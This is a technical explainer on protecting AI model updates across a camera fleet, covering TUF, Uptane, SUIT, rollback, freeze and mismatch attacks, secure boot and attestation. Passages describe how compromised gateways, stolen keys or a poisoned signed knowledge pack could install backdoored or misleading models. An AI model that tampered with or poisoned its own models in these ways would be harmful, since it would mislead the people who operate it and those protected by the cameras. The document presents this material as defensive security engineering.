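In the other two cases, the check has to happen at download. Kliukovkin proposes adding it to KServe's download program, which would compare the files with a pinned digest, verify an OMS signature, or do both. The signature rule would also name the expected model and, where possible, its version, so another model from the same signer wouldn't pass.

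In the proposed "enforce" mode, the server does not start if anything goes wrong, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. This strictness is necessary because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete a signature. The same attacker could also stop new servers from starting by damaging the files, a risk Kliukovkin accepts. This is less of a problem for the cameras, which can reject an update and keep running their old model. A "warn" mode starts the server anyway and reports the problem. It gives no protection and is meant only for the period when a company is introducing signatures.

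The design checks the files once, before the model server starts. Another program with write access to the same folder could change them afterwards, and restarting the model server alone doesn't repeat the check. KServe has adopted the mounted-image path, but the verification design was still a proposal under review when Kliukovkin's study appeared in July 2026.

### How much time delivery and checking take

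Kliukovkin measured three of the four paths, leaving out the one in which KServe fetches an image itself. The tests, registry and storage all ran on one cloud machine with eight virtual processors. He padded a tiny working model with random data to make packages of 2, 14 and 140 GB, then timed how long the server took to give its first prediction. The results are medians of ten runs, or five for the largest package.

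Keeping a copy of the image makes later starts much faster, but the first start can take longer because the container software writes the image to disk and then unpacks it, so the data go through the disk twice. The last column below is the difference between restarting from a saved image and downloading the files from a bucket again.

| Package | First start from a bucket | First start from a mounted image | Time saved at each later start |
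|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 40 s | 39 s | 19 s |
| 14 GB | 138 s | 443 s | 117 s |
| 140 GB | 39 min | 76 min | 40 min |

A mounted image therefore saves time from the first restart with the 2 GB and 140 GB packages, and from the third restart with the 14 GB package. Data still in the machine's memory also sped up the 14 GB bucket downloads, which would not happen with a distant bucket.

Checking a digest adds almost no time if the program computes it while downloading the file. Doing so changed the download time by no more than 0.1% for the 14 GB and 140 GB packages. When the program instead downloaded the whole file and then reread it to compute the digest, the total time rose by 7% for the 14 GB package and by 53% for the 140 GB package, from 37 to 57 minutes. The 2 GB downloads took only a few seconds, and their times varied too much to support a conclusion.

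The site gateways have slower connections, so hashing during the download is even easier there. Kliukovkin didn't measure how much time verifying signatures adds. He wrote the code for the mounted-image path and proposed the verification design himself, but he has published his data and test programs for others to check.

### Gateways that relay and gateways that decide

The damage a compromised gateway can do depends mostly on whose signature the cameras accept. A relay gateway stores packages signed by the company and passes them on unchanged. Each camera checks the company's signature, so an attacker who alters the gateway's stored copy can make updates fail but can't install a new model. The gateway should recheck its copy before serving it, because one damaged file could cause 250 failures.

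A gateway might also convert one general model for the different camera types at its site. The company's signature doesn't cover the converted files, so the gateway has to sign them with its own key, and the cameras have to trust that key. An attacker who takes over the gateway can then sign any model. This exposes the site's 250 cameras if each camera trusts only its own site's key, or the whole fleet if every camera trusts all 40 gateway keys.

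A gateway can also add its own approval to an update while keeping the company's signature. The camera then requires both. The table shows what an attacker who controls each kind of gateway can still do.

| The gateway's job | Withhold or delay an update | Copy the model | Replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays signed packages | Yes | Yes, unless encrypted | Only with another package the company signed |
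| Approves signed packages | Yes | Yes, unless encrypted | Only with another package the company signed |
| Re-signs packages with its own key | Yes | Yes, unless encrypted | With any model |
| Converts and signs packages | Yes | Yes, because conversion needs readable weights | With any model |

Pinning the exact digest removes the remaining way to replace the model in the first two rows, provided the camera gets the pin from the company and not from the gateway. Signatures can't ensure that a gateway delivers an update. An attacker could, for example, delay an update at a chosen site until after a burglary, so the cameras need a way to detect that updates have stopped.

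Converting models on site adds risk and saves little download time. If the company converted them centrally, the gateway at a site with all three camera types would download three converted models instead of one general model. The download would be 6 GB instead of 2 GB and take eight minutes instead of three on the site's line. The company can then test the exact files that the gateways will relay.

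### Separating the manufacturer's signature from local approval

A site may still need control over when its cameras update, perhaps to avoid a restart during opening hours. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) describes a firmware update system for small devices. It lets a local controller decide when updates are installed, but not create them. In the camera fleet, the company would take the manufacturer's role and each gateway would be a controller.

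1. The manufacturer signs a token containing the update's digest, its size and any constraints, such as the device model.
2. It uploads the update and token to a repository, which an untrusted distributor copies.
3. The controller downloads the update and checks it with The Update Framework (TUF), a system of signed records that show which files are genuine and current.
4. The controller applies local rules, such as a maintenance window, and sends the update to the device over an authenticated channel. The use of this channel counts as the controller's approval.
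5. The device checks the manufacturer's signature and the constraints, then installs the update.
6. The device sends the controller an attestation of its new software. If the report is wrong or missing, the controller knows that the update failed.

A distributor in this system can't forge or approve updates. A controller can approve updates but can't forge them, because it lacks the manufacturer's key.

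However, the arrangement is secure only if the controller is. The device leaves the TUF checks to the controller, so a compromised controller could send an older update with the manufacturer's valid signature unless the constraints exclude it. Asokan and colleagues consider attackers who can break into file servers, exploit flaws in the device's software or interfere with the network, but not attackers who have taken over the controller.

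Asokan and colleagues assigned this work to the controller to spare weak devices. On an 800 MHz board, verification took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 14.6 for a full TUF check. On a 25 MHz microcontroller, it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 10.7 for the full check. The microcontroller prototype checked only the manufacturer's signature and left out the controller's separate approval.

A camera that can run a 2 GB model is much closer in speed to the faster board. Saving 12 milliseconds hardly matters when hashing the model takes several seconds. The cameras can therefore check for themselves that an update is current, so the gateways control only when the update happens.

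### Recording which registry accepted a package

A company that uses both a private and a public registry faces another kind of substitution, called dependency confusion. An attacker learns the name of a private package and publishes one with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry. The installer then selects the attacker's package because its version number is higher. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, cites a 2021 demonstration that worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. The usual defence is a setting that specifies which registry the installer uses, but if the setting is wrong, the attack succeeds without warning, and the installed files don't show which registry they came from.

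McCann proposes that every registry should have its own key pair. After the publisher signs a package, the registry checks the signature, the contents and the publisher's right to the package name, then adds a second signature. Customers list which registry may supply which package names, along with a fingerprint of that registry's public key, and the installer rejects everything else. McCann compared eight existing package systems, including npm, PyPI and Docker, and found none that required all of these steps. The closest was Microsoft's NuGet, where registry signatures are optional and the installer doesn't check them by default.

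In the camera fleet, a misconfigured gateway might request "camera-model" from a public registry. Under this scheme, the gateway would reject the returned package for lacking the private registry's signature.

The registry's signature shows that the registry accepted the package, but not who delivered it. Anyone can copy a package with both signatures attached and serve it from another machine. This lets gateways pass packages on, but the record wouldn't identify a gateway that handed out an old copy. The registry's signature alone also wouldn't prevent attackers from reusing abandoned names. The new owner of an account has the right to publish under its name, so the registry would sign the attacker's model like any other. To reject that model, the customer would also have to pin the original publisher's key.

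McCann calculates that a dependency confusion attack has zero probability of success, assuming the attacker can't break into the private registry or obtain its key. The design also has no way to withdraw a stolen key, and customers have to trust the registry's fingerprint the first time they receive it. Checking a package took a few milliseconds, but the test packages were only a few kilobytes, far smaller than the camera model. McCann works for Mashin, whose software platform is the proposal's case study.

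The scheme would add little protection for the cameras if they already require the company's signature and an exact digest. It would be more useful at intake, where the team accepts models from many publishers and may later need to find everything that came from a compromised registry. Until registries offer such signatures, the team can record the source address, commit and digest of each model it mirrors, and sign that record with its own key.

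## Checking and installing an update on the device

A camera that checks only the signature will install any package the company has ever signed. Suppose version 9 of the camera's AI model often missed people in raincoats, and the team fixed this in version 10. An attacker who kept a copy of version 9 can offer it to the cameras years later, and its signature will still be valid. The camera therefore also needs to check that a package is the right one for it now.

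### Four checks after the signature

| Check | What the camera compares | What it stops | What the camera needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | The package's number with the installed one | Rollback attacks | A stored number that nobody can lower |
| Expiry | The expiry date with the current time | Endless freeze attacks | A clock that nobody can turn back |
| Key status | The signing key with the keys it currently trusts | Use of a stolen key after the company withdraws it | An up-to-date list of keys |
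| Compatibility | The hardware, runtime and files in the manifest with its own | Mismatch attacks | Identifiers for its own parts |

A sequence number is a whole number that rises with every release. Each camera stores the number of its installed package and refuses any package with a lower one. A thief with the release key could exploit this by signing a package with the highest number the system allows. Cameras that installed it would then refuse every later update as out of date. The Update Framework (TUF) calls this a fast-forward attack. The company needs a way to reset the stored number, and the stolen key must not be able to authorise that reset.

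Expiry limits how long a device will accept a signed record, which also helps keep new cameras from installing outdated versions. A camera that leaves the warehouse with version 30 would accept version 31 as newer, even if the rest of the fleet is at version 41. If the record for version 31 has expired, the camera refuses it.

Key revocation means telling the cameras to stop trusting a key, usually because somebody has stolen it. A different key has to sign that instruction, or the thief could use the stolen key to revoke the company's replacement. The company also has to sign the current model again with the new key before the cameras stop trusting the old one. Otherwise, a camera that checks its model at every start would reject the genuine model the next time it starts.

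A mismatch attack combines genuine files from different versions of a package. Suppose the label file in version 40 lists "person" first, and the one in version 41 lists it second. A camera with the new weights and the old labels would raise alerts for empty corridors and ignore intruders. A manifest that covers the whole package prevents this if the camera installs all the files together. The manifest should also name the camera type and the version of the runtime, which is the software that loads and runs the model. A model may fail or behave differently on another camera type or runtime version.

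### A camera at version 41 and a dishonest gateway

Suppose the company signs a short statement every day that names the newest version and expires after seven days. On 1 March, a camera runs version 41 and receives a statement that 41 is the newest. The company releases version 42 on 3 March, but an attacker controls the site's gateway. The table shows three things the attacker can try.

| What the gateway sends | Signature | Sequence number | Expiry | Result |
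|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 40 | Valid | Lower than 41 | Not needed | The camera refuses it at once |
| Version 41 again | Valid | Not higher than 41 | Not needed | The camera refuses it at once, if its rule requires a higher number |
| The statement of 1 March, without version 42 | Valid | No change | Valid until 8 March | The camera notices nothing until 8 March |

The camera catches the first two offers by comparing them with what it already has. It can't catch the third this way because it has no record of version 42. The statement of 1 March was true when the company signed it, and the release of version 42 didn't change it. A gateway with a broken internet line would also have no newer statement to offer. The camera can detect that it has gone too long without a newer statement only by checking the expiry date.

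A shorter expiry reveals a freeze attack sooner but causes more false alarms when a site loses its connection. At the air-gapped power station, where someone brings a USB drive once a month, the statement has to stay valid for more than a month, so an attacker there could hide an update for that long.

When the statement expires, a camera should keep running its old model and raise an alarm. If it stopped working, an attacker could turn off all 250 cameras at a site by blocking updates. The same attacker may also block the alarm, so the company should take it as a warning when a site stops reporting.

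Expiry depends on the camera's clock, so someone who can set the clock back to 2 March can keep the old statement valid. The camera can limit this by storing the latest time it has seen in a signed record and refusing any earlier time. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that even without a reliable clock, sequence numbers still block older packages, but the camera can't use them to detect that someone is withholding newer ones.

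### How TUF divides the signing

If one key signs everything, anyone who steals it controls the fleet. TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own key or group of keys. The current specification is in the 1.0 series. FINOS's *Tool Release Metadata*, which describes how one open-source project uses TUF, has a test file for revision 1.0.36.

| Role | What it signs | Where the company would keep the key | What a thief with one key could do |
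|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline, with several people | Nothing, if changes need two root signatures |
| Targets | The digest and size of each package | Offline, with the release team | Nothing, if the snapshot includes the digest of the targets record |
| Snapshot | The versions of the targets records that belong together | Online | Nothing without the timestamp key, if the timestamp includes the snapshot's digest |
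| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Online, where it signs automatically | Hide updates until another record expires |

The last column assumes that the thief also controls a gateway. TUF makes the digests in the snapshot and timestamp records optional, but the company should turn them on. Without them, a thief with the targets key could replace the targets record with a false one that has the same version number.

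A TUF program checks the records in a fixed order: root, timestamp, snapshot, targets. The documentation for *package updater*, part of a TUF library, gives this order. For a camera, the process works as follows:

1. The camera looks for a newer root record. It accepts one only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp record and checks the signature, expiry date and version number.
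3. If the timestamp names a new snapshot, the camera downloads it. It refuses the snapshot if any version number in it is lower than the one the camera has stored.
4. It downloads the targets record and confirms that it matches the snapshot.
5. It downloads the package and compares its size and digest with the targets record.

To install a malicious model, an attacker has to get a false targets record past the snapshot and timestamp checks. Someone who breaks into the company's update server may find the online keys for both checks there, but can't sign a new model with either key.

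The protection is weaker if the server automatically accepts whatever the targets key has signed. A thief with that key could upload a malicious record, and the snapshot and timestamp roles would sign it like any other. The company can prevent this by requiring two people to sign every targets record with separate keys.

If a thief uses the online keys for a fast-forward attack, the root role can replace those keys. The cameras then discard the false version numbers in the timestamp and snapshot records. This recovery is one reason to store the root keys apart from the online keys.

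The records take up little space compared with the 2 GB model. If each package takes up about 300 bytes in the targets record, a year's 36 packages add about 11 KB. The other records should take up only a few kilobytes in a fleet like this one.

A device has to store some of these records more carefully than others. FINOS treats the trusted root record as permanent security data that cache cleanup must not delete, but lets programs delete their copies of the timestamp, snapshot and targets records. A camera should also permanently keep the highest version numbers it has accepted, because its rollback checks depend on them.

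### Two repositories for vehicles

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that run different software. The manufacturer may want to send a particular combination of software to each car. Earlier update systems made this hard to do safely, according to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017). A server with online keys could customise updates on demand, but anyone who broke into it could sign malicious ones. Offline keys were safer, but couldn't be used to sign new instructions for each car as it connected.

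Uptane adapts The Update Framework (TUF) to vehicles with two repositories. The image repository uses offline keys to sign a list of all approved software for every electronic control unit (ECU). The director repository uses online keys to sign a list of the approved updates each vehicle should install. An ECU that performs full verification checks both repositories' records and installs an update only if they agree. The latest version of the standard, 2.1.0, dates from June 2023.

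The company could use the same division to release version 42 gradually. Its director would assign the new model to 100 cameras on the first day, while the release team's offline keys would still protect the list of approved models. An attacker who took over the director could give cameras the wrong approved model or withhold updates, but couldn't add a malicious model to the list.

Uptane lets ECUs that are too weak for all these checks perform partial verification, which checks only the director's signature on its targets record. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0*, an older edition, warns that such an ECU has "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key", because it never downloads the root record that revokes keys. Instead, the manufacturer has to send a new software image that contains the updated root record. The company's cameras are fast enough for full verification, so the company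 has no reason to accept this weakness.

Each ECU also signs a report of the version it has installed. Uptane's *Best Practices* recommends giving each ECU a different signing key and keeping the matching public keys in the director's database. A thief who extracts one ECU's key can then send false reports only for that ECU.

### A manifest for small devices

The IETF's SUIT working group (Software Updates for Internet of Things) has designed a manifest for devices with little memory or processing power. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines the manifest as a short list of commands, such as "compare this digest" or "copy this file". The format was still a draft in June 2026.

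The device verifies the manifest's signature before reading the rest of it, so that an unknown sender can't exploit a bug in the program that reads manifests. It then checks the sequence number and compares the manifest's vendor and class identifiers with its own, in that order, before downloading and installing the file. It checks the installed file against the digest in the manifest, and at each start it checks the file again before running it.

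A class identifier can describe a type of hardware or a piece of software. The draft suggests changing an operating system's identifier whenever an update changes how other programs communicate with it. The camera company could change the runtime's identifier in the same way, so a model for a new runtime wouldn't match a camera that still has the old one. Moran and colleagues warn that an identifier that is too general can match devices that can't run the file.

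The draft also supports groups of files that must change together. The device should confirm that one update supplies every file in the group, which would prevent the mix of old labels and new weights. A company can limit what each signer may change. For example, a contractor's key could have permission to replace the label file but not the weights.

SUIT manifests are small. A signed example for checking and starting one file is 237 bytes, and another that can install a file in either of two storage slots is 396 bytes. A third is 923 bytes with its installation commands and a readable description, but 333 bytes after the device removes both. The signature remains valid because it covers digests of the removed parts. A package with several files would need a somewhat larger manifest.

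The draft requires devices to reject a *lower* sequence number, so a camera at version 41 that follows only this rule could accept version 41 again. One probable reason is that a device may need to process the same manifest again after an interruption or at each start. Reinstalling an identical model does little harm, although repeated installations could wear out the storage and interrupt the camera. A different model signed by a thief under number 41 would be worse. The company should therefore require a higher number for every new installation and allow the same number only for checking or repairing the installed package.

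The basic format also leaves expiry to a separate draft, *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026). A device that supports only the basic format would catch version 40 but might never detect that someone is withholding version 42.

The cameras could use TUF to find the newest package, since they have enough storage and processing time. SUIT would work well for the small door sensors that a site might connect to the same gateway. The two can also be used together, with TUF's records identifying the current SUIT manifest, which describes how to install the update.

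### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reported testing these checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. They applied the checks to an offline assistant's knowledge packs, not to model weights. Their pack contained 950 passages of text and a search index.

One study compared two verifiers. The simpler one accepted a pack if the signature matched any key it trusted and every file matched its digest. The layered one also checked the sequence number, expiry date, key status and compatibility.

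| Pack | Signature and digests only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different search model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| The same, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
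| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Correctly signed pack with false content | Accepted | Accepted |

The simpler verifier accepted six of the nine attacks, and the layered one rejected all nine. Adding the extra checks to the signature and digest checks raised the median time from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds. Hashing a 2 GB model would take seconds instead of milliseconds, but the extra checks should add about as little time as they did here, because they only compare a few short values.

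The layered verifier had a specific check for each attack, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The tests do show how easily an error in one check can defeat the verifier. In the first version, the device kept both the current key and a revoked one in its list of known keys. It accepted a signature that matched either key, then checked whether the key *named in the manifest* was revoked. An attacker could sign a pack with the revoked key and name the current one in the manifest, and the pack would pass both checks.

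Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found this flaw during their own review. They changed the verifier to check the signature only with the key named in the manifest, added the attack to their tests and reran them all. A company that builds its own verifier should test for the same attack.

The pack in the last row differed from the others because the publisher's current key had signed it. For each of 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly, the researchers added five short passages supporting a false answer. With the new pack, the assistant answered none of the 30 correctly. It gave the false answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave another answer to one. A valid signature also doesn't show that a pack's search index matches its text, a gap that the follow-up study *Signed but Steerable* (2026) examines. The layered checks would also pass a backdoored camera model that the company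 had signed by mistake.

The researchers work for securagen.ai, a company that develops commercial software in this area, and they tested only one type of device. They also list several assumptions that they didn't test:

- An attacker can't reset the stored sequence number.
- The device authenticates changes to its lists of trusted and revoked keys.
- The device keeps a separate sequence number for each kind of pack.
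- The files that the device loads are the same ones it verified.
- A crash or power failure can't damage the installation or the stored number.

### Switching to the new version safely

The camera's installer has to make those assumptions true. A common method uses two storage areas, called slots. In this example, slot A holds version 41 and slot B is free.

1. The camera checks the signed records for version 42 and confirms that it has enough space. It stops the download if the gateway sends more data than the signed size, so an attacker can't fill the disk.
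2. It downloads version 42 into slot B while version 41 keeps running.
3. It reads the files back from slot B and compares their digests with the manifest.
4. It loads version 42 and runs it on 50 stored images with known answers. At ten images a second, this takes five seconds.
5. It changes a small record that names the active slot, then starts version 42 on trial.
6. If version 42 runs for an hour without a failure, the camera raises its stored sequence number to 42. Otherwise, it returns to version 41.

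The camera raises its minimum accepted version number to 42 only after the new model passes its trial. If it raised the number earlier and version 42 failed, it would reject version 41, its only working model, as too old. If it never raised the number, an attacker could reinstall version 41 at any time. Once the number is 42, deliberately returning to version 41 requires a separate procedure.

The camera also has to load exactly the bytes it checked, so nobody must be able to replace the file between the check and the load. The safest method is to copy the model into memory, check the digest there and run that copy. The device in one of the SUIT draft's examples does this, checking the file again after copying it from storage into memory. If the camera can't hold the whole file in memory, it can store a signed Merkle tree and check each block against the tree as it reads the file.

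Two slots for a 2 GB model need 4 GB of storage per camera. Across 10,000 cameras, the second slot adds 20 TB. A camera with less storage could overwrite its old model and rely on the gateway to supply another copy if the update fails. That saves 2 GB, but the camera can't detect anyone until the download finishes, and the gateway may be broken or controlled by an attacker.

Power can fail at any point during an update. *System updates and rollback*, Apertis' design document for a Linux system used in embedded devices, describes a device that technicians can't easily reach and that should return to a working state by itself after a power failure, a lost connection or a full disk. The table shows how the two-slot method handles a power failure at each stage.

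| What the camera is doing | What happens after it restarts |
|---|---|
| Downloading version 42 | Version 41 runs, and the download resumes or starts again |
| Testing version 42 | Version 41 runs, and the test starts again |
| Changing the active slot | Version 41 or 42 runs, because both are complete |
| Running version 42 on trial | The camera tries version 42 again, or returns to 41 after several failed starts |
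| Raising the sequence number | Version 42 runs, and the camera raises the number if it hasn't already |

For the third and fifth rows, a write has to take effect completely or not at all. One way to ensure this is to keep two copies of each record, each with a counter and a checksum. The camera overwrites the older copy and, after a restart, uses the newest intact copy.

Moran and colleagues require similar protection in SUIT, where a device must be able to resume an interrupted manifest or apply it again from the beginning. It can do this with a recovery image, commands that are safe to repeat, or a log of completed steps.

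Because of the fallback, someone on site could keep a camera on version 41 by cutting the power during every trial. The camera should record and report repeated failures so the company can distinguish a bad model from possible tampering at the site.

### Secure boot and what the device's holder can still change

These checks are useless if somebody can replace the program that performs them. Secure boot protects that program by checking each piece of software before it runs. The manufacturer permanently builds the first code to run into the camera's chip, along with a public key or its digest. That code checks the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then checks the operating system, which includes the model verifier and its trusted root record, and the verifier checks the model.

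Secure boot often ends with the operating system, so the company has to set up the check on the model itself. Otherwise, a camera could start genuine software and then load a model that someone replaced on its disk. Under the SUIT draft, a bootloader that verifies and starts software has to check the manifest's signature, the manifest's compatibility with the device, and the file's digest. The draft lets a device with limited computing power avoid repeating the signature check at every start. After the first check, the bootloader can mark the manifest with a code made from a secret key, but only if it can keep that key safe.

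Someone who physically holds the camera can still do a lot.

| What the holder does | Does secure boot stop it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the verifier on disk | Yes, at the next start | – |
| Replaces the model on disk | Only if the verifier checks it before loading | Checking the copy in memory |
| Restores an old copy of the whole disk | No, because the old software is genuine too | A hardware counter that can only go up |
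| Turns back the clock | No | Signed time records |
| Exploits a bug in genuine software | No | Security updates |
| Unplugs the camera or keeps it offline | No | An alarm when its reports stop |
| Covers the lens or holds a photo in front of it | No | Checks by people on site |

An attacker can also bring back an old model by restoring an old copy of the disk. If the camera stores its sequence number on the same disk as the model, this brings back both version 40 and the number 40, so every check passes. Some storage chips have a small protected area that can hold the number safely, because someone who has the camera can't restore the area's old contents. The bootloader and operating system need the same protection against rollback, since an older signed version may contain a known security flaw.

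A skilled attacker may also interfere with the chip itself, for example by disturbing its power supply as it checks a signature. Few security cameras can fully resist someone with the right equipment and enough time.

The company can still keep one compromised camera from exposing the others. With ordinary signatures, a camera holds only public keys, which can't be used to sign anything. SUIT also allows message authentication codes, which use the same secret key to create and check a manifest. If all 10,000 cameras shared that key, an attacker who extracted it from one could approve a malicious model for the whole fleet.

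## Finding and repairing devices that run the wrong version

Even if every camera has a well-designed installer, some cameras will end up on the wrong model. After the company releases version 42, most of its 10,000 cameras may install it overnight. On others, the installation will fail and the camera will stay on version 41, possibly for months. To find these cameras, the company has to know which model each camera should run and which one it has loaded.

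### How cameras fall behind without an attacker

| Cause | What happens | What the company sees | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline gateway | None of the site's 250 cameras can get version 42 | Reports from the whole site stop | Fix the gateway or its connection |
| Full storage | The camera has no room for the new package | A storage error, if the camera reports errors | Delete old files |
| Interrupted download | Part of the new package sits in the free slot | The camera still reports version 41 | Resume or restart the download |
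| Expired certificate | The camera and gateway refuse to connect | Many cameras fail on the same day | Install a new certificate, possibly by hand |
| Incompatible runtime | The camera's software can't load version 42 | One camera type fails everywhere | Update the runtime first |
| Success reported too early | The camera reports version 42, fails to load it and goes back to 41 | Nothing unusual | Report only after loading the model |

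The last cause is the hardest to find because the company's records list the camera as up to date. On Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's Raspberry Pi, checking a knowledge pack took about four milliseconds and loading it took 2.7 seconds. A device that reports success right after the check hasn't started loading yet. The program that runs the model should therefore send the report, and only after the new model has processed its first image.

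One missed update can also cause another. Microsoft's *KB5079256* describes an update to Phi Silica, a small language model built into some Windows computers. The model update requires the latest cumulative Windows update, so a computer without the Windows update will also keep running the old model.

### What an outdated model can break

A camera running an old model version still has that version's faults. If version 42 removes a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger can still exploit it on cameras running version 41.

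A device's model can also stop matching the cloud software it works with. Suppose version 41 uses code 0 for a person and code 1 for a vehicle, and version 42 reverses them. Once the company updates its cloud service to match version 42, when a camera still running version 41 detects a person, the service will record a vehicle. The guards will get no alert about that person, even though the camera and the cloud service are both working as designed.

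In some systems, a small language model on the device drafts the next few tokens (units of text) and a large model in the cloud checks them. This method, called speculative decoding, saves time if the cloud model accepts most of the draft. *FlexSpec* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when only the cloud model changes. With the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model drafting each time, the original 70-billion-parameter cloud model accepted 72% of the tokens, a version tuned for mathematics accepted 45%, and one tuned for programming 18%.

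At 18%, drafting often takes longer than letting the cloud model write everything. The mismatch slows the service but doesn't let bad text through, because the cloud model still checks every token. The experiment was small and preliminary, and it changed the subject matter as well as the model, so the figures may not carry over to other systems. Li and colleagues estimate that downloading a new 3.2 GB draft model takes nearly ten minutes on a 4G connection. They propose building future cloud models around a fixed set of shared layers, so that the device's model can stay the same.

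### How common is version drift?

No one seems to have published measurements of how many devices in a real fleet run the wrong AI model. The closest figures describe what developers release. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022) examined 23,466 apps that use AI. Developers had updated 4,818 of these apps, and had changed the models in 2,225 (46%) of those. The study didn't measure how many phones installed the new models.

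Even cloud providers, which control all their own machines, can be slow to find faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made its Claude models' answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

### Keeping an inventory

The company can find outdated cameras by repeating five steps:

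1. **Record the intended version.** For each camera, the release service stores the version it should run and the digest of that version's manifest.
2. **Collect the loaded digest.** Each camera signs a daily report with the digest of the package it has in memory, the time and any recent errors.
3. **Compare.** The service looks for cameras whose digest differs from the intended one and for cameras that haven't reported.
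4. **Retry.** It offers the update again, with a longer wait after each failure. Random delays keep all 250 cameras at a site from contacting the gateway at once.
5. **Isolate.** If a camera keeps failing or reports a digest that the company has never released, the gateway blocks its other connections and a technician investigates.

Cars that use Uptane, the update system for vehicles, do something similar. Asokan and colleagues explain that one main computer in the car collects a signed statement from each of the others and sends them all to the manufacturer with the car's identification number. In the camera fleet, the gateway could collect the statements. It couldn't forge them without the cameras' keys, but it could withhold them.

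Part of the inventory might look like this:

| Camera | Intended version | Loaded version | Last report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | 42 | 42 | 3 hours ago | Up to date |
| 0977 | 42 | 41 | 5 hours ago | Outdated: retry |
| 3120 | 41 | 41 | 2 hours ago | Up to date: gets 42 next week |
| 5208 | 42 | 42 | 9 days ago | Unknown: check the site |
| 8841 | 42 | Unknown digest | 1 hour ago | Isolate |

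Camera 5208 was running the right model when it last reported nine days ago, but someone may have replaced the model since, so the time of the last report matters. If a dashboard counts such cameras as up to date, its results will look better the longer cameras go without reporting.

The intended version can also depend on the hardware. In January 2026, Microsoft listed Phi Silica version 1.2601.1268.0 for computers with AMD processors and version 1.2511.1326.0 for those with Intel processors. An administrator who expected the AMD version on every computer would have counted every Intel machine as outdated.

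These reports can remain small and private, since a digest and an error code reveal nothing about what the camera saw. *TinyMLOps*, the overview of machine learning on small devices, warns that sending input data to the cloud for monitoring undermines one of the main reasons for running a model locally.

### What retries can and cannot fix

Suppose each attempt to update a camera succeeds 97% of the time and every attempt is independent of the others. The expected number of outdated cameras after n attempts is

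10,000 × 0.03^n

That gives 300 cameras after one attempt and about 9 after two. But if the gateways at two sites have stopped working, their 500 cameras can't receive anything, and the formula applies only to the other 9,500.

| Attempts | Outdated, all gateways working | Outdated, two gateways dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 785 |
| 2 | 9 | 509 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 500 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 500 |

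The last column never falls below 500, however often the cloud retries. If 95% of cameras are up to date overall, the rest could be a few cameras at every site or every camera at two sites. The company should therefore group the failures by gateway, camera type and software version before it schedules more retries.

Grouping failures by site can reveal a shared fault after the first update attempt. If failures were independent, a site with 250 cameras would have seven or eight outdated ones on average. The chance that any of 40 such sites would have 20 or more is below 1 in 200, so 20 failures at one site probably have a common cause.

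Repairing a dead gateway usually means sending a technician or a replacement. If the site's internet line still works, the cameras could download the model directly from the cloud in about eleven hours. The power station's cameras can't do this, so they stay outdated until someone brings the next USB drive.

### Three ways to check what a camera runs

The inventory is only as reliable as the reports it holds. To check which version a camera runs, the company can rely on the camera's own report, ask for attestation (a report signed by the camera's hardware), or send test images with known answers.

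| Evidence | What it shows | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's own report | Which model the camera's software claims to have loaded | Almost nothing | Faulty or compromised software reports the wrong digest |
| Attestation | Which software and model the camera measured as it loaded them | A security chip and a list of approved values | Someone changes the model in memory afterwards |
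| Test images | How the running model answers those images | A few seconds of computing and a set of suitable images | An attacker recognises the test images, or two models give the same answers |

The camera's own report is enough to find ordinary failures, such as a full disk. A signature on the report proves which camera sent it, but an attacker who controls the camera's software can make it sign a false digest. Attestation is better for sites where the company expects tampering. Test images can reveal faults that a digest can't, such as a runtime that loads the right file but computes wrong answers.

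### How attestation works

Attestation depends on a record that the camera makes as it starts. Unlike secure boot, the "authenticated boot" that Asokan and colleagues describe lets any software run but records its digest. With a typical security chip, the process would work as follows:

1. Before each program starts, the program before it computes its digest and sends it to the chip. The model loader does the same for the model package.
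2. The chip combines each digest with the value it already holds: new value = H(old value, digest), where H is a hash function. Software can't set the value directly, so only the same digests in the same order produce the same result.
3. The company's server sends the camera a random number.
4. The chip signs the final value and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the value with those it has approved.

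The random number prevents an attacker from resending a report that the camera signed last week. Each camera also needs its own key, or an attacker could submit a genuine camera's report in place of a compromised camera's.

As with secure boot, the record has to extend to the model itself, or a camera with a replaced model would pass.

The list of approved values also needs upkeep. With three camera types, two operating system versions and two model versions in use, the server has to accept 12 combinations. Microsoft recommends that approved updates come only from a trusted build system, so that a change someone makes on site appears as a mismatch instead of being accepted as normal.

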